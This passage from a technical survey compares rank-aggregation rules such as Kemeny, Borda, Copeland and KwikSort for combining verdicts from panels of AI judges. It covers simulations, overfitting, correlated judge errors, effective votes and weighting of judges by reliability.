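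The earlier four-item example from *Close and Sort* shows how bad the result can be. The ranking A, B, D, C overrules only one majority, but that majority has the largest weight. Using the log-odds before division by ten, this ranking has a total of 11, while the best ranking, C, A, B, D, has a total of 39. All the weights add up to 61, so the regret is 28/61, or 0.46. This is far higher than any average in the Arena-Hard test.

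To see how often this happens, the researchers generated 2,000 random tables of each size, all of the special kind for which CloseSort is exact:

| Items | Tables on which ignoring the weights gave a worse ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 22.9% |
| 8 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 35.5% |
| 16 | 46.0% |
| 32 | 63.6% |

The increase is partly because a longer list has more places where a mistake can occur, and even a tiny loss counts as a failure. The tables also contain unusually many cycles, because the arrows that define them point in random directions. In a related simulation with 14 items, 99.9 percent of the random profiles had a cycle.

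On the Arena-Hard judgements, ignoring the margins increased regret very little. One version of CloseSort puts the items in the same circular order but chooses where the ranking starts by counting majorities, regardless of their size. Its regret was 0.001 higher than CloseSort's in profiles with a cycle and slightly lower in those without. This comparison tests only one step of the method, so margins could still matter elsewhere. But the Copeland rule ignores margins and still had a lower regret than the Borda count, which uses them. For short lists of similar systems, how a method uses the margins seems to matter more than whether it uses them.

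### Simulations with 40 and 50 items

The best figures for longer lists come from simulations by Phung and Hamel in 2026. They generated rankings of 40 or 50 items from the Mallows model, with 100 panels for each combination of list length and number of judges. Each judge was very noisy, ordering two neighbouring items correctly only 53 percent of the time.

Their fast methods cut the list into blocks, rank each block exactly if it has no more than a set number of items, and put any larger block in random order. The simplest version uses only the majorities to find the blocks. Another first settles as many pairs as possible with the tests described earlier for fixing pairs in advance, plus a greedy step that also accepts pairs for which the two sides of the test are equal. Some of these extra pairs can be wrong. Here are the results for 40 items when the largest block that the method would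 rank exactly was 12:

| Judges | Score gap, majorities only | Score gap, greedy pairs added | Optimal out of 100, majorities only | Optimal out of 100, greedy pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.29% | 10 | 65 |
| 5 | 2.45% | 1.52% | 17 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.50% | 0.30% | 31 | 76 |
| 15 | 0.57% | 0.17% | 42 | 74 |
| 20 | 0.51% | 0.09% | 50 | 87 |

With 50 items and four judges, the two methods had gaps of 6.36 and 2.18 percent and found the optimum 0 and 8 times, respectively. With 20 judges, the gaps fell to 0.54 and 0.04 percent, and the methods found the optimum 36 and 90 times.

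These gaps are small compared with the proven factors, which allow Kemeny costs several times the minimum. But none of the gaps are for the Borda count or the simple greedy methods, and some are larger than necessary because oversized blocks were ordered randomly. Even ordering those blocks by Borda score would probably have reduced the loss. In other experiments, Phung and Hamel found that the Copeland rule tended to give lower Kemeny costs than sorting by Borda score, as it did on Arena-Hard.

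Small panels are harder for two reasons. First, their majorities are less reliable. Under the Mallows model with this much noise, a judge correctly orders two items that are ten places apart 68 percent of the time. A majority of five judges is right about 81 percent of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 93 percent. Each wrong majority between distant items can create cycles with many of the items in between, and these cycles join all the items involved into one block. The largest majority block had on average 29 of the 40 items with 15 judges and 37 with five.

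The second reason is that panels with an even number of judges can tie. Four judges split 2 to 2 on about 37 percent of neighbouring pairs, while 20 judges split 10 to 10 on 17 percent. A tie leaves no majority to separate two blocks, and with four judges the largest block contained nearly the whole list.

The greedy step failed in different ways with four and with five judges. With four judges it settled 99.9 percent of the pairs, which left almost nothing to search. But its choices were all compatible with a Kemeny ranking for only 65 of the 100 panels, the same 65 that got optimal results. With five judges its choices were always compatible, but it settled only 86 percent of the pairs. The largest block still had about 30 items on average, far above the limit of 12, and much of the list ended up in random order.

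Raising the limit to 20 helped some versions more than others. With four judges, the gap for the version that uses majorities alone fell from 6.25 to 2.81 percent, while the gap for the greedy version stayed at 1.29 percent. At the higher limit, a more careful version, which accepts only pairs that some Kemeny ranking is sure to satisfy together, did about as well as the greedy version or better on most of the 40-item panels. With ten judges, it had a gap of 0.11 percent and 91 optimal rankings, compared with 0.24 percent and 79 for the greedy version. Guessing pairs is mainly useful when there is too little time to search larger blocks.

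A panel of AI judges usually has fewer than ten members, which puts it at the difficult end of the table. But AI judges probably agree far more than these simulated ones, which would make the exact ranking easier to find. Phung and Hamel also had to solve every panel exactly to calculate the gaps. Lists of 40 or 50 items may need a proper solver, but they can still be ranked without loss.

### KwikSort and repeated search

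KwikSort, which sorts the items around random pivots, has a much better proven factor than the Borda count for complete rankings. In tests it has still missed the optimum most of the time. Romano and colleagues ran several methods on 83 real and simulated problems with a known optimum, most of them with 20 to 90 items. These problems allow ties in the combined ranking. The random methods got 100 runs each, and only the best run counted:

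| Method | Optimal, out of 83 | Average loss in correlation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 72 | 0.000007 | 0.00008 |
| BioConsert | 66 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| KwikSort with ties | 17 | 0.0025 | 0.008 |
| KwikSort | 4 | 0.063 | 0.90 |

The loss is the drop in average correlation with the judges, measured with a version of Kendall's τ that allows ties, so we can't compare it directly with a score gap. Without ties, a loss of 0.063 would mean about 3 more disagreements per judge for every 100 pairs. KwikSort's average loss is misleading because a few very bad results pulled it up. On nine out of ten problems, the loss was at most 0.054.

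BOLT and BioConsert both start from existing rankings, such as those of the judges, and improve them. BOLT took at most 13 seconds, while BioConsert took up to 193. Improving a reasonable ranking seems to work much better than rerunning KwikSort in the hope of a better random result.

Franch and colleagues reached a similar result with 11 simulated judges. They compared KwikSort with a method that uses a *quantum annealer*, a device that searches for good solutions to problems with many yes-or-no variables. For lists of up to 15 items, repeated KwikSort runs found equally good rankings in less time. On the lists of 30 and 50 items, 100,000 runs of KwikSort never matched the annealing method's best ranking, and the gap in quality grew with the length of the list. A repair step after each run might have changed this, because plain KwikSort never goes back to correct the order of a pair it has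 separated.

Another approach gives every item a score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) tested this on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. For sets with at most ten items, it compared the resulting rankings with the exact Kemeny rankings. In each size group, an average of at most 4.3 percent of pairs were in the opposite order, or about 2 of the 45 pairs in a list of ten. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method put it first 92 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the size of the list (up to 500 items). The Kemeny rule always puts it first, so even a method that reverses few pairs can pick the wrong winner.

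### Older comparisons and panels of several AI judges

Researchers have made such comparisons since at least 2012, when Ali and Meilă published *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking: What Works When?*, which Phung and Hamel still cite.

*An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (Lv, 2014) tested panels of about the size needed for AI judging. Each panel had five rankings of 6 to 12 universities. The rankings came from one publisher in different years, from different publishers in the same year, or from a random generator. Lv compared exact dynamic programming with the Borda count and a heuristic from earlier studies. The heuristic's Kemeny costs were very close to the exact ones, and the Borda count's were the highest. The exact method was fastest on rankings from a single publisher and slowest on random ones, because it used similarity between the rankings to limit its search.

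No published test seems to measure the score gap on panels of AI judges. *LLMs Judge Themselves* compares several rules on a real panel, but it measures their agreement with human rankings.

The closest is an experiment by Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, a paper on ranking the arguments in a debate. Six AI judges ranked the arguments, and the researchers combined the rankings in two ways, with the Borda count and with a greedy approximation to the Kemeny rule. They then reported how far the most distant judge was from each result, on average over the debates:

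| Arguments per debate | Pairs | Distance from the Borda order | Distance from the greedy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 204.2 | 204.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 48.7 | 49.2 |

The two methods look almost the same here, but this is weak evidence of how much either one lost. The Kemeny rule minimises the total distance to all six judges, and a ranking can have a lower total while being further from the most unusual judge. Misra and colleagues also give no exact ranking for comparison, though one would be easy to compute for the shorter debates. Going by the timings in *Close and Sort*, dynamic programming takes about two seconds for 20 items, so all 250 of the shorter debates would need less than ten minutes.

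## Checking whether a lower Kemeny cost gives a better verdict

A panel's final ranking can be wrong because the method misses the ranking that best summarises the judges' rankings, or because the judges are wrong about the items. The score gap measures only the method's error, but people who use the ranking care about the combined error. When the judges are mistaken, a better summary of their rankings can be further from the truth.

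The five-judge example shows how. Three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A:

| Ranking | Kemeny cost | Wrong pairs if the three judges are right | Wrong pairs if the two judges are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (Kemeny) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C, D (Borda) | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A, D (largest total margin first) | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If the two judges are right, each extra disagreement with the panel brings the ranking one pair closer to the truth.

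We don't know in advance who is right, so it makes more sense to compare the average number of wrong pairs. The Mallows model lets us calculate this, assuming again that all orders were equally plausible before the judging. With p = 0.7, the Kemeny ranking has 0.64 wrong pairs on average and the Borda order has 0.83. But with p = 0.6, the Kemeny ranking has 1.28 and the Borda order has 1.18. With judges this weak, the orders that put B above A have a total probability of 55 percent, although A, B, C, D is still the most likely single order.

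### Overfitting

A narrow majority is often due to chance. If five judges can't tell two items apart and pick at random, they split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible cases. An exact method treats these majorities as real and finds the ranking that follows them most closely, so it fits some of the noise in this panel, a problem known as *overfitting*.

One remedy is to smooth the pairwise table before ranking. We fit a simple model to the whole table and rank the items by the fitted values, so each comparison also affects the estimates for other pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, reduces the table to one score per item.

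*Close and Sort* tested a more flexible kind of smoothing in a simulation with 5,120 tables of 14 items. The researchers started from true log-odds, drew 4, 16 or 64 random comparisons for each pair, and ranked the items in several ways. For the smoothed ranking, they replaced the noisy table with the nearest rank-two table and ran CloseSort on it. They then scored each ranking on the true log-odds.

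| Comparisons per pair | Loss, smoothed | Loss, exact optimum of the noisy table | Loss, Borda | Smoothed ranking beats the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 68.6% |
| 16 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 84.7% |
| 64 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 85.7% |

The loss is the difference between a ranking's score on the true log-odds and the best possible score. The exact optimum had, by definition, the best score on the noisy table, but it usually scored worse than the smoothed ranking on the true one. As expected, overfitting did less harm with more data, and the exact method's loss fell from 14.0 to 1.9. The smoothed ranking improved even faster, so it beat the exact optimum more often.

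This result depends on the smoothing model being right. The true tables all had rank two, so smoothing removed noise without removing any of the signal. A table for 14 items has 91 pairs, but a rank-two table has only 25 free numbers, which may be too few to describe real preferences. In that case smoothing would also distort the signal, and *Close and Sort* doesn't establish whether that harm would outweigh the benefit of removing noise.

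The simulation also doesn't support using the Borda count as a shortcut, because the exact optimum of the noisy table had a much lower loss than the Borda order at every sample size. But nearly all of the true tables contained cycles, which a single score per item can't represent. If the items had a true order without cycles, the Borda count would do much better.

### Six models ranking one another's answers

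The most direct comparison of rules on a real panel is in *LLMs Judge Themselves*. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each model ranked all six answers, including its own. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question with eight different rules and compared each result with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Here are the average correlations on GenOverall, a set of general questions written by GPT-4:

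| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| "Kendall" | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| "Spearman" | 0.289 | 0.328 |
| Instant runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |

The *Dodgson* rule ranks items by the number of swaps between neighbours in the judges' rankings needed to make each one a Condorcet winner, fewest first. *Instant runoff* repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places. The Pearson values appear to be correlations between ranks, which penalise one badly misplaced model more than τ does.

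The paper concludes that the Kemeny rule works best. On this dataset it has the highest Pearson correlation, but the Dodgson rule has the highest τ. The Kemeny rule's τ is 0.014 higher than the Borda count's. Since six models make 15 pairs, that difference is about one more correct pair in every ten questions.

Either lead could be due to chance. The researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 questions, but the average ranks they report, such as 2.521 and 2.313, are rounded multiples of 1/48, which suggests they averaged over 48 questions. The results vary a lot between questions, with standard deviations of about 0.53 for Pearson and 0.36 for τ. If the two rules' results were independent, the standard errors of the differences would be about 0.11 and 0.07, larger than the leads of 0.065 and 0.014.

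That test is too strict because both rules combine the same judges' rankings of the same answers. Their results must rise and fall together, which makes the difference between them less noisy. If the results had a correlation of 0.95 across questions, the standard errors would be about 0.024 and 0.016. The Pearson lead would then be fairly convincing, but the lead in τ would still be less than one standard error. The results for individual questions would settle this, but the paper gives only summaries.

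The other datasets offer stronger evidence. The Kemeny rule had a higher average Pearson correlation than the Borda count on all ten, by 0.047 on average. If the two rules were equally good and the datasets were independent, the Kemeny rule would do better on all ten about once in a thousand times. However, the datasets aren't fully independent because the judges are the same.

But part of this lead may have nothing to do with the rule. With complete rankings, the rule labelled "Kendall" should give the same results as the Kemeny rule, yet it scored lower than "Kemeny" on all ten datasets, by 0.027 on average. Missing replies, ties or differences between the programs must explain the difference. Ties are likely with six judges, and a program that breaks them in a fixed order may match the human ranking better by chance.

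The average-rank, Borda and "Spearman" rules must also produce the same order on complete rankings, apart from ties. "Spearman" minimises the squared differences in rank, as does sorting by average rank. Yet their values of τ on GenOverall range from 0.322 to 0.348, a wider spread than the Kemeny rule's lead over the Borda count.

With the "Kendall" results instead, the average lead over the Borda count shrinks to 0.020, but the lead is still positive on all ten datasets, so a small real advantage seems likely. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of six models lowers the Pearson correlation by 0.057.

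The published numbers also call for some caution. An appendix gives different results for GenOverall, with 0.436 for Kemeny, 0.414 for Borda and 0.452 for Dodgson. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average reported for instant runoff is too high to be possible given the reported quartiles and maximum.

### The comparison with accuracy

*LLMs Judge Themselves* also compares its peer rankings with a simpler approach, ranking the models by how many questions they answer correctly. For this test, the researchers averaged each model's rank in the Kemeny rankings over all the questions in a dataset. These are the correlations of the resulting rankings with the human ones:

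| Dataset | Pearson, accuracy | Pearson, peer ranking | τ, accuracy | τ, peer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEval (exams in Chinese) | 0.227 | 0.714 | 0.138 | 0.467 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.319 | 0.941 | 0.086 | 0.867 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.311 | 0.907 | 0.298 | 0.733 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.894 | 0.733 |

The paper says that the peer ranking did better on every benchmark, but on MMLU, accuracy did better by both measures. The peer ranking's τ of 0.733 means that two of the 15 pairs were reversed. Three tied pairs and no reversed ones would give the 0.894 reported for accuracy. With only six models, reversing one pair can change τ by 0.13, so differences of this size are weak evidence in either direction. The differences on the other three datasets are much larger.

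Averaging ranks over questions is the Borda count with questions in place of judges. The peer rankings in this table therefore use both rules, and the table includes no ranking that uses only the Borda count. The table does show how much combining many questions helps. On creative writing, the Kemeny rankings for single questions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.486 with the human ranking, while the ranking for the whole dataset reached 0.914. No change of rule except dropping instant runoff made nearly as much difference.

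### Removing contradictions before training

Liu and colleagues tested whether removing an AI judge's contradictory verdicts makes a better reward for training. They compared their greedy method with other rewards, training Qwen3-14B five times with each. These are the average scores on Arena-Hard and their standard deviations:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Greedy removal of contradictions | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
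| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Plain win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Removing a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Reversing a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |

The greedy method's lead of 1.3 points over plain win rates has a standard error of about 0.67. With five runs each, that lead is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four different prompts for the judge, and the greedy method won each time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average lead of 1.2 points is more than three times its standard error, so the improvement is probably real. One of these prompts was supposedly the one used for the main results, but both methods scored about a point lower with it than in the table, which shows how much such scores can vary.

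The greedy method's lead over HodgeRank is only 0.4 points, well within the noise. HodgeRank computes scores whose differences match the verdicts as closely as possible. When the judge has compared every pair, each answer's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers, which is the Borda count in another form. The study therefore doesn't show that the greedy method gives a better reward than the Borda count.

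HodgeRank's 0.9-point lead over plain win rates is also odd. If a tie counts as half a win, the two rewards become identical once the training method rescales them within each group of answers, so the difference must come from the treatment of ties or from chance. Rank Centrality may have scored badly because of a mistake. In the published steps, its random walk moves from winners to losers, which would give the worst answers the highest rewards.

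On other tests the greedy method had a clearer lead over plain win rates. It scored 8.06, compared with 7.58, on the first turn of MT-Bench, and 8.56, compared with 8.44, on WritingBench. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, it led again on MT-Bench, but the two were nearly level on WritingBench (8.37 and 8.39). HodgeRank was compared only on Arena-Hard, so we don't know whether it would have done as well on these tests.

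None of this shows whether a lower Kemeny cost would help further. The caption of one table lists the Kemeny rule among the methods, but no table or appendix gives a result for an exact Kemeny ranking.

It is unclear which greedy method produced the scores. The paper's text describes the method of Eades, Lin and Smyth, but its main diagram shows all the answers sorted once by wins minus losses. The two methods can give very different rewards. In the earlier example, the method of Eades, Lin and Smyth lowers the best answer's reward from 3 to −2, while sorting once, with ties settled by the direct comparison, raises it to 4.

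Liu and colleagues also used a simulation to check whether the discarded verdicts were wrong. The simulated judge's verdicts followed a true order of 8 to 12 answers, except for random errors. On average, 85 percent of the verdicts that the greedy method discarded were errors, compared with 20 percent if verdicts were discarded at random. This supports using contradictions to detect random errors, but not to detect a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers.

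### Picking the best of ten answers

Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea on tasks that mostly have a correct answer, which is a better standard than agreement with voters. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three much smaller models compared them in pairs. The researchers added up the three judges' verdicts, ordered the answers with a version of the Eades, Lin and Smyth method that takes the number of votes into account, and discarded the verdicts against that order. The top answer was then correct, or preferred in the case of AlpacaEval, this often:

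| Benchmark | Contradictions kept | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.25 | 71.86 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 30.98 | 32.95 |
| MATH | 74.29 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K | 87.17 | 89.76 |
| GAIA (tasks for AI assistants) | 12.68 | 13.74 |
| Average | 54.87 | 56.98 |

The table has no error margins, and the gain on HumanEval amounts to only about four of its 164 problems. But removing contradictions also helped each of four single judges on all five benchmarks, so it improved the result in all 25 comparisons.

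The comparison may make the method look better than it is, though. Hu and colleagues rank each answer by how many others it can reach through a chain of verdicts, and break ties alphabetically. Answers in a cycle can all reach one another, so they tie. When three judges split 2 to 1 on a pair, the combined graph has arrows in both directions between the two answers. If the researchers used the same ranking step without removing contradictions, many answers would have been in alphabetical order. The Borda count can handle such data and would have been a fairer baseline.

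The results with Qwen2-72B as the only judge come close to that comparison, because they include the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the same order as the Borda count when the judge has compared every pair. Bradley–Terry averaged 53.88 and the greedy method 55.02. The whole difference comes from HumanEval, where Bradley–Terry scored 62.83 and the greedy method 68.90. Both averaged about 51.6 on the other four benchmarks.

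Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach finds the true order with enough judges, if each verdict is independent and more likely right than wrong. The proof applies to the exact removal of contradictions, but the experiments used the greedy method. For ten answers and judges that are right 80 percent of the time, the proof guarantees a 95 percent chance of finding the true order only with at least 167 judges, which is far more than anyone would use.

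In another experiment they ranked 30 models on each question, combined those rankings using several rules, and compared the results with AlpacaEval's own leaderboard. The Kemeny rule reached a correlation of 0.711 with the leaderboard, while a rule based on pairwise majorities reached 0.772. The majority rule did better in all eleven versions of the experiment. With 30 models the Kemeny rankings may not have been exact, and AlpacaEval is itself an automatic benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show which ranking was closer to the truth. It does contradict the idea that the Kemeny rule always agrees best with an outside standard.

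### More data or a better rule

The amount of data can matter far more than the choice of rule. Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on maths contests, using average accuracy over all 80 attempts per problem as the reference. When the other 71 methods also used all 80 attempts, their average τ with the reference was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the contest. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a typical method reversed about five pairs relative to the reference.

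With one attempt per problem, the best method reached only 0.78 to 0.86, or roughly 13 to 21 reversed pairs. On the hardest contest, 21 methods tied for the best result. Someone with a fixed budget would have gained more from extra attempts at each problem than from trying all the methods.

The experiment also shows that smoothing with the wrong information can make a ranking worse. Hariri and colleagues had each model generate one extra answer per problem without random sampling, and used it to steady the ranking. With one ordinary attempt, this reduced the variation in τ between repetitions by 16 to 52 percent. It also raised the average τ on three contests, but lowered it by 0.02 on the hardest. When they pooled all four contests, the best result without the extra answers was 0.865, and adding them gave 0.786.

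Stability can also be misleading. On the pooled problems, a version of the Nanson rule best reproduced its own 80-attempt ranking from a single attempt, with a τ of 0.892. But its agreement with the accuracy ranking was only 0.807, compared with 0.865 for ranking by accuracy on the single attempt. Choosing a rule by its stability, as with the split-half test proposed by Berker and colleagues, could therefore lead to a rule that is further from the answer key.

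## Allowing for judges that share errors or favour themselves

More questions and a better rule reduce random errors, but they can't remove a mistake that most of the judges make together. In the five-judge example, three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. Suppose the three that agree are versions of one model. The Kemeny rule then returns that family's ranking, while the Borda count puts B first because the other two judges put A last. Here is what happens if the family as a whole gets fewer votes:

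| Votes for the family | Kemeny ranking | Borda scores of A, B, C, D | Borda order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 9, 12, 7, 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D in that order, A anywhere | 6, 10, 6, 2 | B, then A and C tied, then D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A | 3, 8, 5, 2 | B, C, A, D |

Counting the family once moves A from first place to last in the Kemeny ranking. Under the Borda count, B wins in every row.

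Which row is right depends on whether the three judges make mistakes independently. If they do, their agreement is real evidence and they should get three votes. If they share a flaw, such as favouring long answers when A is the longest, they should get about one vote between them. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether they share a flaw, because three accurate judges would also agree.

The Borda count does not remedy this. Suppose the family ranked B, C, D, A and the other two judges ranked A, B, C, D. Counting the family once would then give A, B, C, D under the Kemeny rule, but the Borda count would still put B, the family's favourite, first, with 7 points to A's 6.

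### Effective votes

Most families probably fall somewhere between three separate judges and one judge repeated. Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to measure this. If m judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r = 0 every judge counts fully, and with r = 1 the whole panel counts as one judge. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation r was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

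The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best single judge on 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best judge, by 2.5 and 6.5 points. However, identifying the best judge requires correct labels, and human annotators also disagreed on many of these items.

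These tests used majority votes on labels, so applying their results to rankings is an inference. The closest test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the same judges had 1.99 effective votes. Pairwise counts add up verdicts on pairs like these, so a count of 9 to 0 is probably much weaker evidence than nine independent verdicts would be.

If all the judges are equally correlated, the correction shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the Kemeny ranking and the Borda order stay the same but deserve less trust. With r = 0.391, each of five judges counts as 0.39 of a vote. In the five-judge example, if each judge gets a pair right with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, the Mallows model gives A, B, C, D a 75 percent chance of being the true order. Counting each judge as 0.39 of a vote, as a rough correction, lowers this to 41 percent and makes B slightly more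 likely than A to be the best item (49 percent against 47).

Family was a poor guide to shared errors in Kohli's main test. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.44 have 1.6 effective votes and two with a correlation of 0.39 have 1.4, so the family in the five-judge example would keep a narrow majority.

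Other panels do somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 on RewardBench, which gives 3.5 effective votes.

Judges also share the mistakes they are most confident about. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three AI judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the cases where one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors, 96.0 percent of the AI judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3 percent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Some of this shared error may not affect rankings.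 Jev and the AI judges gave lower grades than people did on six of those datasets, and lowering every grade by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When the judges agree on almost everything

Some panels agree so closely that the choice of rule hardly matters. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian exams for aspiring judges. Four AI judges from three companies scored the answers. To measure their agreement, the researchers used *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

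W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's Borda score and the average Borda score. In the five-judge example S is 53 and W is 0.42. On Magis-Bench W was 0.984.

Converting each judge's published scores into a ranking gives 253 pairs of models to compare. The published values of τ resolve two ties in the rounded scores. The four judges agree on 233 pairs, split 3 to 1 on 14 and split 2 to 2 on 6. There are no cycles, so the lowest Kemeny cost is 14 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 26. Because of the even splits, 40 rankings reach this minimum, all with the same top three. The Borda order is one of them, so its score gap is zero.

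A high W doesn't show that the ranking is right. Four judges that ranked answers only by length would have a W of 1. The models' average scores also ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and judges can easily agree on differences that large. Leaving out any one judge reversed at most three pairs, but this test can't detect an error that all four share.

Pires and colleagues also gave the judges answers that a model had written with access to the official marking guide. All four judges gave these answers nearly full marks, so they can recognise an answer that follows the guide closely. The test did not measure whether they would notice a subtle legal error in an ordinary answer, and Pires and colleagues recommend having people check a sample.

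### Estimating each judge's reliability

Two papers from early 2026 estimate the judges' reliability and the ranking together, without any correct answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_k × (u(a) − u(b)))).

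Here u is an item's score and g_k is judge k's sensitivity. A judge with g_k near zero chooses almost at random, so its verdicts have little effect on the fitted scores.

They applied this to 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, with ten AI judges. Including the sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a human ranking from 0.9699 to 0.9955 and reduced the sum of squared differences in rank from 40 to 6. Three swaps between neighbouring models would be enough to produce a sum of 6. The weighted version also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although its score was only 0.728, against 0.725 for the next model.

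Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use nearly the same model but fit it to the probabilities that judges assign to each answer instead of their final choices, so the method only works with models whose probabilities are available. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, weighting eight small judges raised the average rank correlation with people from 0.494 to 0.505, but the best judge alone reached 0.504. On a set of chat replies, weighting raised the panel's correlation from 0.585 to 0.598.

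Both methods estimate how closely a judge agrees with the ranking they construct, not how accurate the judge is. In the five-judge example, the best-fitting order is A, B, C, D, and the three related judges receive the highest reliability because they match that order perfectly and outnumber the other two. Xu and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent once the model accounts for item quality and judge sensitivity. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct answers, no method of this kind can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

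### Modelling the causes that judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from whatever else influences the judges. They assume that a few hidden factors affect the scores of many judges at once. One factor is quality, and others may be length or style. The method has three steps:

1. Measure how the judges' scores vary together over many answers.
2. Separate the effect of the hidden factors from direct links between particular judges.
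3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality, and weight each judge by how closely its scores follow it.

A second version, for verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors. It then identifies the factors from the patterns across all three groups.

With 11 to 20 small judges, the first version had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. The largest reduction in error was 26.8 percent, relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback. Relative to plain averaging on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9 percent.

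The results for verdicts and preferences were less even. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, the first version was right 54 percent of the time, plain averaging 63 percent and the second version 70 percent. The second version is meant for this kind of data, but the first did better on two of the six datasets, so someone without labels couldn't tell which to trust.

The method also assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' ratings. If length influences them all more, the method will measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when this is a risk. Kohli expects the same shortage of independent votes to limit methods of this kind, but did not test CARE.

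A theoretical result helps explain why some outside information is usually necessary. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, ask when a judge's scores reveal the true order of several models. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and a model is right on a share q of questions. If the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, it accepts

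f + (t − f) × q

of the model's answers. This share rises with q whenever t is above f, so even a weak judge ranks the models correctly given enough questions.

But t and f must be the same for every model, and they won't be if the judge favours its own answers or a style that some models use more than others, so Vossler and colleagues don't let judges score models from their own family. They also prove that, with three or more grades, the true order can be impossible to recover, however many answers the judge scores.

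### Weighting or removing judges

The Borda count, like the Kemeny rule, can use weights if we multiply each judge's points by its weight. Giving each of the three related judges a weight of one third produces the last row of the family table under both rules.

Weighting by accuracy helps little when the judges are about equally good. In Kohli's main test, weighting raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, even though the weights came from correct labels. The judges were right on 64 to 72 percent of items, so even log-odds weights would range only from 0.59 to 0.93. Weights this close together rarely overturn the majority on a panel of nine judges.

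Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between the judges' errors. These weights raised accuracy from 92.7 to 94.1 percent on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7 to 86.2 percent on a reasoning test. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three judges, weighting raised agreement with human annotators from 0.50 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

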